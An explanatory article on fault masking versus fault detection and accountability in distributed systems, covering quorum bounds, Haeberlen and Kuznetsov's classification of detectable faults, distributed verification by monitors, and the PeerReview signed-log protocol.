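# Fault detection and accountability as alternatives to fault masking in distributed systems

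## Masking faults and detecting them

A distributed system is a group of computers that do one job together by sending each other messages. Online file stores, payment networks and the Internet's routing system all work this way. Each participating computer or running program is called a *node*. In a system with many nodes, something is usually broken, and designers have two broad ways to handle this. *Fault masking* runs the same service on several nodes and has them vote, so that users never see the errors of a limited number of faulty nodes. *Fault detection* lets errors occur and then finds the node that caused them. Detection provides *accountability* if it also produces evidence that any third party can check and that can never be used to blame a node that did its job.

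*Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021) distinguishes fault tolerance from accountability by timing. Fault tolerance, which includes masking, uses extra machines and coordination in advance so that failures do no harm. Accountability provides "undeniable evidences" against the failed component afterwards.

### Nodes, signatures and networks

The mildest way for a node to fail is to stop. In worse failures, a disk returns corrupted data, a bug produces wrong results, an intruder takes over the machine, or the owner decides to cheat. A *Byzantine fault* is any departure of a node from its protocol (the rules it is supposed to follow), including lying and colluding with other nodes. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors.

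Nodes that run the same service on the same requests are *replicas* of one another. Comparing their answers only makes sense if the service is a *deterministic state machine*, a program whose output is completely determined by its current state and the next input. Two copies that start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order must give the same answers. The order matters. If an account holds 100 euros and withdrawals of 80 and 70 euros arrive almost together, whichever is processed first succeeds and the other fails. Two healthy replicas that process them in different orders will therefore disagree about which withdrawal succeeded.

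Fault detection also relies on two cryptographic tools, digital signatures and hash functions. With a *digital signature*, a node marks a message using a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the mark using the matching public key. A *hash function* condenses data of any length into a short digest. Changing one letter of the data changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. A node that signs a digest therefore commits itself to an entire file or history in a few dozen bytes.

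In a *synchronous* network, every message arrives within a known time limit, so a node that misses the deadline is at fault. An *asynchronous* network has no such limit. Messages between correct nodes eventually arrive, but a node can't tell whether another node is dead or just slow, however long it waits. A *partially synchronous* network has a time limit that starts to hold at some unknown moment. This is a reasonable model of the Internet, which delivers messages promptly most of the time.

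### Four replicas and one liar

Masking must provide both *safety*, which means that correct nodes never accept conflicting results, and *liveness*, which means that the system eventually carries out each request. These requirements conflict, and that conflict determines the number of replicas.

Suppose the account has four replicas, A, B, C and D, and D is faulty. An order of withdrawals becomes final once three replicas have signed votes for it. The number of signed votes needed for a decision, here three, is called a *quorum*. D now sends A and B a signed vote for "80 first" and sends C a signed vote for "70 first". Signing two statements that a correct node would never both sign is called *equivocation*. It is the most useful tactic a faulty replica has, but it fails here. "80 first" can get votes from A, B and D, while "70 first" has only C and D and would need A or B to vote twice,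 which correct replicas never do. If D goes silent instead, A, B and C still make a quorum. Real protocols add further rounds of voting so that a split among the correct replicas does not leave the system stuck. The customer can trust a result once two replicas report it, because at most one replica is faulty.

The scheme fails with three replicas. One of them may be silent, so the replicas must be able to proceed on two votes. A and the lying replica can then agree on "80 first" while B and the lying replica agree on "70 first", and both withdrawals go through.

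The same reasoning gives the general rule that masking *f* faults takes *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 replicas. Up to *f* replicas may never answer, so a quorum can have at most *n* − *f* members, or liveness fails. Any two quorums of that size share at least 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* replicas. For safety, the shared replicas must include at least one correct one, so *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, which gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. At the minimum *n*, a quorum has 2*f* + 1 members. The rule has to allow for *f* silent replicas and also for *f* faulty replicas that answer, because the silent ones may be correct but slow.

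That last step depends on not knowing how long to wait. In a perfectly synchronous network, a deadline would distinguish slow nodes from failed ones, and the bound would loosen. Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli (2021) state in *Polygraph Accountable Byzantine Agreement* that no protocol can guarantee correct operation once a single malicious party controls more than a third of the processing power, unless communication is perfectly synchronous.

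### The case for letting errors show

Yumerefendi and Chase proposed making accountability a design goal in its own right before any general method for achieving it existed. In *Trust but verify* (2004), they argued that network services should keep digitally signed records of their actions, or signed snapshots of their state, and use them later to detect tampering and prove who was responsible. They repeated the principle in a 2005 workshop paper, *The Role of Accountability in Dependable Distributed Systems*, but acknowledged that techniques that would work for any application were still missing. In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (2006), Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel credited them with the idea and claimed to have such a technique.

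In this scheme, every node has a detector, a module that watches the messages of the other nodes. When the detector finds a fault, it tells the local application, which can stop dealing with the faulty node. Once all correct nodes have done the same, the faulty node is isolated. The detector must be complete, meaning that whenever a correct node observes the effects of a fault, the system eventually produces evidence against at least one faulty node. It must also be accurate, meaning that no valid evidence against a correct node ever exists. Detection can be delayed. For example, a node that equivocates sends two conflicting messages that each look plausible, and no one can notice until both have reached the same correct node.

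Detection needs only *f* + 1 nodes because a disagreement can be settled without a majority vote. Suppose X answers a customer, and Y later reruns the request and gets a different answer. X has signed both its inputs and its answer, and the service is deterministic, so anybody who has the program can run it on the signed inputs and see which answer is correct. One correct checker is enough, and any group of *f* + 1 nodes contains one because at most *f* are faulty.

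The result does not break the 3*f* + 1 bound, because detection guarantees less than masking. A longer version of *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* notes in a footnote that detection systems do not guarantee safety, so X's customer may already have received the wrong answer. The same caution applies to that version's comparison between masking, which has a limit of one third faulty nodes, and detection, which still works when 90 percent are faulty. Below its limit, masking ensures that users get no wrong results, while detection at 90 percent ensures only that someone will eventually be able to show where the wrong results came from, and there could be a great many of them.

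Detection is a weaker guarantee than masking, but it needs less computing and hardware. Suppose a service must survive one faulty machine and receives 100 requests a second on average and 200 at the daily peak. Masking needs four replicas, and all of them must process every request promptly because the client waits for most of them to respond. Each machine must therefore handle the peak, for a total capacity of 800 requests a second. Detection needs two machines, which split the accounts between them. Each answers its own customers immediately and checks the other's work when load is low. Every request runs twice rather than four times, which halves the computing. Two machines that handle 100 requests a second each are just enough, so the total capacity is 200, a quarter of what masking needs.

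Haeberlen and colleagues say more simply that each machine in a detection system need only handle the average load. This is slightly optimistic, though it holds in the example because two machines running at the average rate can together answer a peak of twice the average. If the peak were 500 requests a second, each machine would need capacity for 250, even without checking. The total would still be a quarter of what masking requires, 500 against 2,000, because at the peak each request is answered once rather than four times. With a perfectly flat load, there are no quiet hours for checking, and the advantage shrinks to two to one.

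Masking also requires more messages than detection. The replicas must reach consensus on the order of requests before any of them answers, and the number of messages grows quickly with the size of the group. Adding servers can even lower throughput. A detection system doesn't need consensus. Its replicas don't have to stay closely synchronized, nodes can bundle many checks into one message, and changing the group's membership is easier. The longer version of the paper compares a masking protocol that Castro and Liskov published in 1999 with PeerReview, the authors' own detector, in which nodes keep signed logs that others replay. The masking protocol uses 18*f*² + 9*f* + 2 messages per request, and PeerReview uses *f*² + 3*f* + 2.

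| Faults to survive (*f*) | Machines, masking | Machines, detection | Messages per request, Castro and Liskov | Messages per request, PeerReview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 29 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 92 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 191 | 20 |

These are paper calculations. They count messages whatever their size, and the authors left the experimental evaluation to a later publication, *PeerReview* (2007).

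Masking is useful only if the replicas do not all fail for the same reason, so ideally each has a different operating system, different application software and a separate power supply. Haeberlen and colleagues observe that this is easier to arrange with fewer machines, which is another reason to prefer small groups.

### Evidence in place of a vote

Cost aside, detection offers a way to settle accusations between nodes, which outvoting does not. *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, gives the example of a node that claims to have sent a message to a second node, which denies receiving it. A third node cannot tell whether the first never sent the message, the second is lying, or the network lost it. But the third node can deliver the disputed message to the second node itself. A correct node will accept the message and sign an acknowledgement,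 which the third node passes back to the first to settle the dispute. If the second node still refuses, the third node has directly observed its failure to respond. In a synchronous network, that would prove the second node faulty. In other networks, it supports only suspicion, which the second node can lift at any time by answering.

Disputes like this are common where the nodes belong to different owners. The Internet's routing system consists of competing companies that carry each other's traffic under bilateral agreements. When Haeberlen and colleagues wrote, administrators traced routing faults by telephone, sometimes during long outages. These companies have reason to withhold information, and one that is falsely blamed has no good way to clear itself. A signed record helps a company support a justified accusation or refute a false one.

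Voting among replicas is a poor substitute for signed evidence, which does not depend on who is in the majority. Yumerefendi and Chase point out in *Strong Accountability for Network Storage* that a majority of replicas can collude to frame another one, and that replication gives outsiders little protection when a single company controls the service and all its replicas. The kind of signature also matters. Many systems authenticate messages with a secret key that both parties share, which is fast and adequate for keeping out strangers but useless as evidence, because either party could have forged the message.

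### Harm that cannot wait

Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their approach is that detection is insufficient for faults with serious and irreversible effects. Their example is the deletion of all copies of an important document, since proving who did it does not restore the document. They recommend detection for faults whose effects are limited or recoverable, such as freeloading (using a shared service without contributing to it), censorship and denial of service.

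The boundary between reversible and irreversible harm is less fixed than the example suggests. Another of their applications is a file system that takes regular backup snapshots. The operator can recover corrupted files from the last good snapshot, but only until the corrupted data has spread into the backups. So whether harm is reversible depends partly on how soon somebody detects it, which makes it riskier to save resources by leaving checks until quiet hours. An operator who puts off the checks until night is assuming that no fault during the day will become irrecoverable before then. That is reasonable for many services, but probably not for one that sends money abroad or opens valves in a chemical plant, so such a service has reason to mask faults.

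A system may have reason to use both masking and detection. Masking hides errors from users, and it can hide them from operators too, because masking protocols generally don't try to identify the faulty replica. In the four-replica example, D might become faulty in March and be outvoted until June without anyone repairing it. If B then fails too, the group has two faulty replicas but is guaranteed to tolerate only one, and its correct answers until then gave operators no warning. Haeberlen and colleagues describe this accumulation and suggest using a detector to find and eject faulty replicas, which keeps the group within its bound. The detector needs only one correct node, so it can still produce evidence if the bound is exceeded and the vote is no longer reliable.

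Similarly, according to a talk abstract on the Max Planck Institute for Informatics website, accountability complements fault tolerance in general and can replace it in systems that promise only best-effort service, where users already expect occasional wrong or missing answers.

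## Which faults can be detected

Completeness means that a detector misses no faults, and accuracy means that it makes no false accusations. No detector on a real network can guarantee both without exceptions, so the exact wording of each guarantee matters.

### Completeness and accuracy

Haeberlen and colleagues start from ideal forms of two guarantees, completeness and accuracy. Ideal completeness means that whenever a node becomes faulty, every correct node *exposes* it, that is, obtains proof of the fault. Ideal accuracy means that no correct node ever exposes another correct node.

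Their example is a small protocol in which every node lends out ten units of a resource such as storage space. A client requests some units, and the server grants the request if it has enough left and otherwise holds it back. The client sends a release message when it has finished. Suppose server B lends five units to A and, while A still has them, eight to C. A and C each see an ordinary grant. They can discover that B has lent thirteen units when it has only ten only if they compare their messages.

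A detector that works from messages can't reach ideal completeness. It can't detect an overheating processor unless the heat changes what the node sends, and it can't distinguish a message that a node is ignoring from one still in transit. Faulty nodes may also fail to report one another's faults. The guarantees of PeerReview, a detector that replays signed logs, therefore cover a narrower set of faults.

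To define that set, Haeberlen and colleagues associate every message with a *history*, the list of everything its sender had received and sent up to that point. A history is valid if a node that follows the protocol could have produced it. Two histories are consistent if one is the beginning of the other. A message is observable if it leads, directly or through further messages, to an event at a correct node.

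A node is *detectably faulty* if it sends an observable message with an invalid history, or two observable messages with inconsistent histories. For example, B might show A a history without the loan to C, and show C a history without the loan to A. Each history is valid alone, but they are inconsistent because neither is the beginning of the other. A node is *detectably ignorant* if it is not detectably faulty but never acknowledges some message that a correct node sent it. The *accomplices* of a detectably faulty node are the nodes that send messages as a result of its offending message. An accomplice may be a correct node that reacted in good faith.

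PeerReview's completeness then has two parts:

- Every correct node eventually suspects every detectably ignorant node, and does so forever, because that node never gives the answer that would lift the suspicion.
- If a node is detectably faulty, every correct node eventually exposes, or suspects forever, that node or one of its faulty accomplices.

Accuracy is weakened much less. A correct node never exposes another correct node, though it may temporarily suspect one that is slow.

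The completeness guarantee allows the detector to catch an accomplice and miss the node that started the trouble. Suppose X sends an illegal message to Y, which is also faulty, and Y acts on it when dealing with correct nodes. The correct nodes may isolate only Y. X then needs another accomplice to reach them, and Haeberlen and colleagues observe that the harm to correct nodes must eventually stop if the number of faulty nodes is finite. They give no limit on how long that takes.

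### Four classes of fault

*The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) examines what any detector could achieve, whereas PeerReview's guarantees apply to one system. It treats a detector as an addition to an existing protocol. The nodes run the protocol unchanged, but they also send some extra messages and repeatedly output a list of the nodes they currently consider faulty.

In this model, a fault consists of a protocol *A*, a run *e* of the system, a set *C* of correct nodes and a set *S* of suspects, at least one of which is faulty. The nodes in *C* must name at least one faulty suspect. A small *S* makes the accusation precise. If *S* contains every node outside *C*, the correct nodes know only that at least one of the other nodes is faulty.

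Each fault belongs to one of four classes, depending on what the nodes in *C* could work out if they pooled all their signed messages:

- A fault is *non-observable* if everything they have seen could have happened with no faulty node at all.
- It is *ambiguous* if they can be sure that some node is faulty but not that the faulty node is in *S*.
- It is an *omission* fault if they could pin it on *S*, but only by knowing that some message was never sent or never received.
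- It is a *commission* fault if the messages that nodes did send and receive are enough to pin it on *S*.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's example shows how much the choice of suspects matters. Nodes F and H are each supposed to send D a number between 1 and 10, and D is supposed to send their sum to K. K receives 23. The largest legitimate sum is 20, so K can infer that at least one of D, F and H is faulty, but not which or how many. In the actual run, F sent 12, H sent 5 and D added them wrongly, so F and D are both faulty. But K would also have received 23 if F had sent 7, H had sent 16 and D had added correctly, or if F had sent 7, H had sent 5 and only D had been faulty. Any of the seven possible combinations of faulty nodes could have produced 23.

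With *S* = {D, F, H}, this is a commission fault, because the signed 23 could not exist if all three were correct. With *S* = {D}, the same run is ambiguous, because D may have added correctly. If D had reported 15 instead, and F and H had not revealed what they really sent, the fault would be non-observable, because 7 + 8 = 15.

The formal definitions use a set π(*A*, *Z*, *X*), which contains every run that fits the facts *Z* and in which all the nodes in *X* follow the protocol *A*. If the set is empty, at least one node in *X* must be faulty. *Z* can be either φ⁺, which is what the nodes in *C* can prove about messages sent and received, or φ±, which adds the facts about messages not sent or not received. *N* is the set of all nodes.

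| Class | Condition | Can a detector find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | π(*A*, φ±, *N*) ≠ ∅ | No |
| Ambiguous | π(*A*, φ±, *N*) = ∅ and π(*A*, φ±, *C* ∪ *S*) ≠ ∅ | No |
| Omission | π(*A*, φ±, *C* ∪ *S*) = ∅ and π(*A*, φ⁺, *C* ∪ *S*) ≠ ∅ | Yes |
| Commission | π(*A*, φ⁺, *C* ∪ *S*) = ∅ | Yes |

Every fault falls into exactly one row. Assuming fewer nodes are correct, or using fewer facts, can only add possible runs, so π(*A*, φ±, *N*) ⊆ π(*A*, φ±, *C* ∪ *S*) ⊆ π(*A*, φ⁺, *C* ∪ *S*). If one of these sets is empty, so are the sets inside it. This leaves four possibilities, in which either none of the sets, only the first, the first two, or all three are empty.

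### Why no detector finds the other two

The impossibility proof constructs two runs that look identical to the correct nodes but require different verdicts. In the non-observable case, the good run has F send 7, H send 8, and D correctly report 15. In the bad run, F sends 8, H sends 5, and D still reports 15. F, H and D collude, so they can share their private keys and send K the same messages as in the good run, including any extra messages the detector exchanges. K runs a deterministic program on the same inputs, so it must issue the same notifications in both runs. Completeness requires that, in the bad run, K eventually name a suspect in every notification, while accuracy requires that, in the good run, K keep issuing notifications that omit that node, so K cannot satisfy both.

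The proof for ambiguous faults has the same form, with a culprit inside *S* in one run and outside it in the other. Let *S* = {D}. In the first run, F sends 18, H sends 5, and D correctly reports 23. In the second, F sends 7, H sends 5, and D wrongly reports 23, but F covers for D by signing an 18 after the fact. K sees the same evidence in both runs, yet would have to clear D in the first and accuse it in the second. If *S* also includes F, the fault is detectable, because F's signed 18 proves F faulty in both runs.

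The accuracy and completeness requirements are weak, so if they cannot be met for non-observable and ambiguous faults, stricter ones cannot be met either. Accuracy allows a correct node to accuse another correct node repeatedly, as long as it also keeps withdrawing the accusation. Completeness does not cover nodes that follow the original protocol but sabotage the detector's extra messages, so the designer does not need a second detector to monitor the first.

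Haeberlen and Kuznetsov describe a detector that works for commission faults. Every node attaches its complete history to what it sends, and every recipient forwards a copy to a fixed group of *f* + 1 watchers, at least one of which must be correct. When D sends 23, its history must include the signed numbers it received. If those numbers add up to 23, one of them exceeds 10, and its signature proves that whoever sent it is faulty. If they don't, D is faulty. K could not tell from the sum alone who was to blame, but any history D can supply identifies at least one faulty node. PeerReview uses the same principle with compact signed logs instead of full histories.

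Watchers can suspect a node of an omission fault but can never prove it to others, because the missing message might still arrive. They forward each undelivered message to its destination themselves, and they suspect a node for as long as a correct node with the same latest history would have to send something after receiving those messages. A correct node eventually answers, which lifts the suspicion. If a node never answers, it stays under suspicion forever. "Detectable" therefore has a weaker meaning for omission faults than for commission faults, whose detection also produces the portable evidence that accountability requires.

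The classification assumes that the network is asynchronous and that signed messages are the only evidence. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that in a synchronous network, correct nodes could safely and permanently suspect the node responsible for an omission.

### The price in messages

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also worked out how many messages the correct nodes must send, in the worst case, for each message of the original protocol. The answers are exact because, for each case, they prove that no detector can use fewer messages and give a design that achieves this minimum.

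Detecting commission faults takes *f* + 2 messages for each message in the original protocol, where *f* is the maximum number of faulty nodes. Suppose a protocol's only rule is that a node must never send the same string of bits to two different nodes. A duplicate can be detected only if some correct node learns of both copies. Nobody knows in advance which two messages will match or which nodes are correct, so *f* + 1 watchers must see every message. The original delivery brings the total to *f* + 2.

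Detecting omission faults takes 3*f* + 4 messages for each original message, including the original. A watcher that learns of a message from its supposed sender can't be sure that the sender delivered it, so the watcher has to deliver it again. Each of the *f* + 1 watchers therefore adds three messages: one from the sender to the watcher, one from the watcher to the destination, and one back from the destination. With the original delivery, the total is 3(*f* + 1) + 1.

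Some systems also need *agreement*, meaning that if one correct node permanently lists a node as faulty, all correct nodes eventually do. Agreement doesn't increase the number of messages needed to detect commission faults, because a proof convinces everyone and the watchers need to broadcast it only once per faulty node. For omission faults, however, a groundless suspicion can arise and vanish after every message, and all correct nodes must adopt and drop it together. When more than (*N* − 1)/2 nodes may fail (and *f* < *N* − 2), where *N* is now the number of nodes, there is no reliable majority to follow. Detecting omissions with agreement then takes (*N* − 1)² messages for each message the system sends.

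| Faults to detect | Messages per original message | *N* = 10, *f* = 5 | *N* = 100, *f* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, with or without agreement | *f* + 2 | 7 | 52 |
| Omission, without agreement | 3*f* + 4 | 19 | 154 |
| Omission, with agreement | (*N* − 1)² | 81 | 9,801 |

If a majority of nodes is certain to be correct, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov suggest leaving detection to a committee of 2*f* + 1 nodes, with the other nodes following the committee's majority. They estimate, without proof, that this takes about *N*(2*f* + 1) messages. For ten nodes of which two may fail, that is 50 messages, compared with 81 without a committee. If four may fail, the estimate rises to 90, so in a group this small the committee saves messages only when few nodes can fail.

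These figures ignore the size of messages, so they don't predict network traffic. The designs that achieve them attach a complete and ever-growing history to each message. The lower bounds can also be too high for real systems, because they assume that no node can hold a message back to send it with later ones, which may never come. A system with clocks can wait a few seconds and then send what it has. The gap between the rows is the more durable finding, since making all nodes agree on who is silent takes far more messages than making them agree on who lied.

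### Readings, accomplices and loopholes

Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, an input that other nodes can't check. A correct station would send the same message in a real gale, so the fault is non-observable. Other stations nearby or a satellite image could reveal the error, but a disagreement between two stations doesn't prove that either broke its protocol. If the protocol only requires a station to send what its instrument shows, a station with a broken instrument is following the rules. Signatures prove who reported a value, which helps an investigator decide whom to ask, but they don't show whether the value is true.

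In the lending protocol, a fault can be visible only to an accomplice. Suppose C already holds units from B and asks B for more without releasing them, which the protocol forbids. B can detect this but does not report it. A receives only a correct grant from B, so it has no grounds for accusing either node. Haeberlen and colleagues consider such a fault of little practical importance because the faulty nodes behave correctly towards the correct ones.

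That is persuasive as long as the harm reaches a correct node through messages. Suppose C has five units and illegally obtains four more from B, leaving B with one. A then asks B for three, and B holds the request back. If an auditor asks B for its log, B can include C's second request, which C signed and which proves C faulty. If B leaves it out, then according to the log B had five free units and should have granted A's request. Either way, the auditor can detect a fault once A is affected. But some harm never reaches a correct node as a message, so this kind of accountability protects secrets poorly. For example, two faulty storage nodes can pass a customer's private files to each other without any correct node receiving anything unusual.

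A node can also follow the protocol but defeat its purpose. For example, Haeberlen and colleagues' lending protocol can deadlock, with nodes waiting for one another forever while each obeys the rules. A fault detector neither prevents this deadlock nor identifies a node responsible for it. If the designers change the protocol so that correct nodes can never deadlock, a node can cause a deadlock only by breaking a rule, and the detector can then identify that node. Bugs in the reference implementation also count as correct behaviour, because that program defines what a correct node would have done.

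Another example is a shared storage system in which users declare how much space they will contribute. If the protocol lets users declare zero, a user who takes space and gives none has committed no fault, but if it sets a minimum, the detector can expose anyone who refuses to store that much.

The wording of such a rule can affect whether it is enforceable. Haeberlen and colleagues point out elsewhere that a node can falsely claim to be out of disk space, and nobody can check the claim without knowing the state of its disks. A rule that allows a node to refuse data when its disk is full is therefore unenforceable. Designers could instead require every node to accept its first ten gigabytes, whatever the state of its disk. That rule is enforceable because a breach consists entirely of messages, but it is harsher, since a node whose disk fails through no fault of its owner breaks it. Designers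 who want provable faults often have to replace a condition that only the node can observe with an obligation that others can check.

### Certifying that nothing went wrong

Faults may have occurred even if a detector has exposed nobody. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2026) studies what is needed to certify that a run was correct. In its model, several monitors each see part of what a system did. Up to *t* monitors may lie or keep silent, but they can't tamper with the system they watch. An outside client collects the monitors' verdicts to determine whether the run was correct.

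They prove that the correct monitors can reconstruct the complete run if and only if at least 2*t* + 1 monitors saw every event. For example, if one monitor may lie and only two saw an event, the liar can conceal it. The one remaining report then looks the same as a false report from a lying monitor. With three observers, at least two honest reports remain, and one liar can't produce two. If monitors can crash but never lie, *t* + 1 observers are enough.

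The client needs *t* + 1 matching verdicts, whether they report a fault or its absence, so that at least one comes from a correct monitor. But a monitor must see more of the run to certify that there was no fault than to find one. Two replicas that decided on conflicting results have broken an agreement protocol, and nothing the monitor learns later can change that, so it can report the violation as soon as it has seen both decisions. A monitor that has seen only matching decisions may have missed a conflicting one. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that, for agreement and several similar properties, only a monitor with the complete run can safely declare it correct.

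This does not contradict the 2009 classification, which requires only *f* + 1 watchers to detect a fault. Those watchers pass on signed messages that anyone can check, so one honest watcher can prove a fault whatever the others claim. The client in the 2026 model receives only verdicts, which are no more reliable than the monitors that issue them. Detection may also wait indefinitely for evidence, whereas monitors issuing a certificate must at some point decide that nothing is missing. With five faulty observers, proving a fault takes six watchers and certifying that there was none takes eleven.

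Rodríguez and colleagues apply their result to Chainlink, a network that supplies prices and other outside data to programs on blockchains. Each of 3*f* + 1 nodes signs a price observation. A leader, a role that rotates among the nodes, combines at least 2*f* + 1 observations into a report, and the blockchain receives the median. According to a security analysis they cite, a dishonest leader can shift the reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47 percent without leaving a detectable trace, because the leader chooses which observations to include. Every observation in the report can be genuine, and an honest leader on a slow network might well have ended up with the same ones, which would make the fault non-observable in Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's terms. An auditor would need the complete set of observations to tell the difference, and deployed protocols don't reconstruct that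 set because doing so takes extra time and messages.

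## PeerReview: signed logs checked by replay

The minimal detector in Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's proofs attaches a complete history to every message, which would soon overload a real network. PeerReview, which Haeberlen and colleagues had built two years earlier, sends much less data. Each node keeps a log of its own messages and hands out short signed digests of it. A few other nodes, its *witnesses*, periodically fetch the log and replay it on their own copy of the program. If the replay's outputs differ from those in the log, the signed log is proof of a fault.

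Haeberlen and colleagues introduce PeerReview with a simplified version, FullReview. One trusted machine relays every message, so all nodes see the same messages in the same order. Every node keeps a log about every other node and checks it against a formal specification of the system, so a wrong message exposes its sender to everyone. But few systems have a relay that all parties trust or a complete formal specification, and the work grows at least with the square of the number of nodes. PeerReview replaces the relay with tamper-evident logs and the specification with a reference implementation, and it has witnesses check each node instead of having every node do so.

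### The log and its signatures

A *tamper-evident log* is a record whose owner cannot alter, delete or fork entries without leaving proof. The owner adds an entry at the end for every message it sends or receives and for every other input and output of the program. At intervals it also stores a snapshot of the program's state. Entry *k* consists of a sequence number *s*ₖ, a type *t*ₖ such as "sent" or "received", and the content *c*ₖ. With each entry, the node computes a hash:

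*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ H(*c*ₖ))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value that everybody knows. Each hash depends on the one before it, so a change to entry 14 alters its hash and the hash of every later entry.

The chain alone does not bind its owner, who could change entry 14 and recompute the rest. The *authenticator* does. It is a signed statement that entry *k* has the hash *h*ₖ:

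*α*ₖ = σ(*s*ₖ, *h*ₖ)

Here σ is the owner's signature. A node that has given someone the authenticator for entry 20 has committed itself to that entry and all earlier ones. If an auditor requests entries 11 to 20, the owner must supply them along with hash 10. The auditor recomputes the chain and compares the last hash with the signed one. Any other set of entries would produce a different hash, barring a collision, which is infeasible to find. In the experiments, an authenticator took 156 bytes regardless of the log's length.

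Logs can't grow forever, so each node may discard entries older than some limit, which Haeberlen and colleagues put at several months. An exposed node stays exposed, because anyone can check the proof against it without the discarded entries. A fault goes undetected if the evidence first surfaces after the node has deleted the entries, so the limit should be much longer than any likely network outage.

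Two earlier storage systems used similar records. CATS, the storage service in Yumerefendi and Chase's *Strong Accountability for Network Storage*, needs a trusted place to publish its digests, and its rules for checking logs apply only to storage. PeerReview needs no trusted publisher and can check any deterministic program. In SUNDR, a 2004 file system for untrusted servers, a server that shows two users different histories must hide each user's later changes from the other or be detected. PeerReview instead has witnesses who actively collect and compare the histories.

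### Five protocols

The *commitment protocol* requires the sender and receiver to log every message. Before A sends B a message, A logs it and attaches the authenticator for the new entry and the hash of the previous entry. B recomputes the new entry's hash from these and discards the message if the signature doesn't match. Otherwise B logs the receipt with A's authenticator and returns an acknowledgement with B's own authenticator. Each side then has signed proof that the other logged the exchange. B can't log a message that A never sent, because the entry would lack A's signature.

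The *consistency protocol* checks that a node keeps only one log. Every node that receives authenticators from B passes them on to B's witnesses. At intervals, each witness picks the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and asks B for all the entries in that range. If B keeps a single log, the entries form one chain that contains the hashes in all the other authenticators. The witness then looks through B's entries for authenticators that B received from other nodes, and sends them to those nodes' witnesses. If every node has *w* witnesses, this last step can take *w*² transmissions for each message, but without it B could shield an accomplice by never forwarding the accomplice's authenticators.

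In the *audit protocol*, a witness starts the reference implementation from a recent snapshot, feeds it the inputs in the log and compares its outputs with the logged ones. The program is deterministic, so any difference means that the node did not follow it. To save bandwidth, the node sends only hashes of its outputs, which the witness compares with hashes of the replayed outputs. The witness can then give the log segment and the authenticator to anyone, who can repeat the replay without trusting the witness.

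The *challenge/response protocol* handles nodes that refuse to acknowledge a message or hand over their logs. The waiting node sends a challenge to the other node's witnesses, who pass it on and suspect that node until it answers. A challenge contains either the unacknowledged message or two authenticators, in which case the node must supply the log entries between them. Any third party can tell from the challenge that a correct node could answer it. A correct node that never received the message can accept it when challenged.

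Finally, in the *evidence transfer protocol*, every node regularly fetches the challenges and proofs that witnesses have collected, in practice only about the nodes it deals with, and checks them itself. It then labels each of those nodes *exposed* if there is a valid proof, *suspected* if there is an unanswered challenge, and *trusted* otherwise. In their technical report, Haeberlen and colleagues list exactly two kinds of valid proof: a signed log segment that contradicts an authenticator from the same node, and a signed segment that fails replay. Correct nodes ignore anything else, so accusations without evidence do not spread through them.

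### A node that keeps two logs

In the lending protocol of the previous section, B had ten units, lent five to A and, while A still held them, lent eight to C. To hide this, B keeps two versions of its log that are identical through entry 14. In the version for A, entry 15 records A's request and entry 16 records the grant of five units. In the version for C, entry 15 records C's request and entry 16 records the grant of eight.

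The commitment protocol forces B to sign both versions of its log. A accepts B's acknowledgement and grant only if B sends authenticators for entries 15 and 16 of A's version, and C receives authenticators for the same entries of C's version. A and C never communicate with each other, but each forwards its authenticators to B's witnesses. A witness, W, now holds two different hashes for entry 15, both signed by B, and asks B for the log. Whichever version B returns contradicts an authenticator that B gave to either A or C. W combines the returned segment with that authenticator into a proof. Other nodes fetch and check the proof, then mark B as exposed.

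Sequence numbers must increase but may skip values, so B could avoid a direct conflict between authenticators by using 15 and 17 for A and 16 and 18 for C. But when W asks for all entries from 15 to 18, B has no valid segment to return, because the hash of entry 18 leads back through 16 to 14 and skips 15. If B makes up a different entry 18, it contradicts the authenticator for that entry, and W again has proof. If B returns nothing usable, every correct node suspects B for as long as the challenge stays open.

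W also detects the fault if B keeps a single, accurate log. The log shows thirteen units on loan, and when W replays it, the reference implementation holds back C's request, which B granted. B can't make the loan look legitimate by inserting a message in which A returns its five units, because the entry needs an authenticator that only A can sign.

B is most likely to escape detection if C is also faulty and withholds B's authenticators. This works only while C's dealings with B do not affect correct nodes. Suppose C uses the eight units to do something for a correct node, D. C's message to D commits C to a log, which C's own witnesses replay. If the log omits B's grant, C did something that a correct node with that log could not have done. If the log includes the grant, it also includes B's authenticator, which C's witnesses send to W.

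Detection time depends on how long nodes collect authenticators before sending them on in batches and how often witnesses audit. In most of the experiments, nodes held authenticators for five seconds and witnesses audited every ten seconds. Longer intervals reduce traffic but give a faulty node more time to do damage.

### What the guarantees depend on

Haeberlen and colleagues base the design on six assumptions:

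1. The program under audit is deterministic.
2. A message from one correct node to another eventually arrives if the sender retries often enough.
3. Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, or an input that produces a given hash.
4. Each node has a key pair that is bound to a unique identity, and nobody can forge a correct node's signature.
5. Each node has access to a reference implementation of every program it may have to audit, and this implementation can save its state in a snapshot and restart from one.
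6. Each node and its witnesses together include at least one correct node.

If the sixth assumption fails for a node, PeerReview may miss that node's faults, but it still never exposes a correct node. The same happens when all of a node's witnesses share its bug, and adding more witnesses with that bug doesn't help. If the first or fifth assumption fails, a correct node can fail replay, because the proof that PeerReview never exposes a correct node relies on replay reproducing that node's outputs exactly. An operator who accepts missing some faults can therefore use fewer witnesses, but relaxing determinism risks exposing correct nodes.

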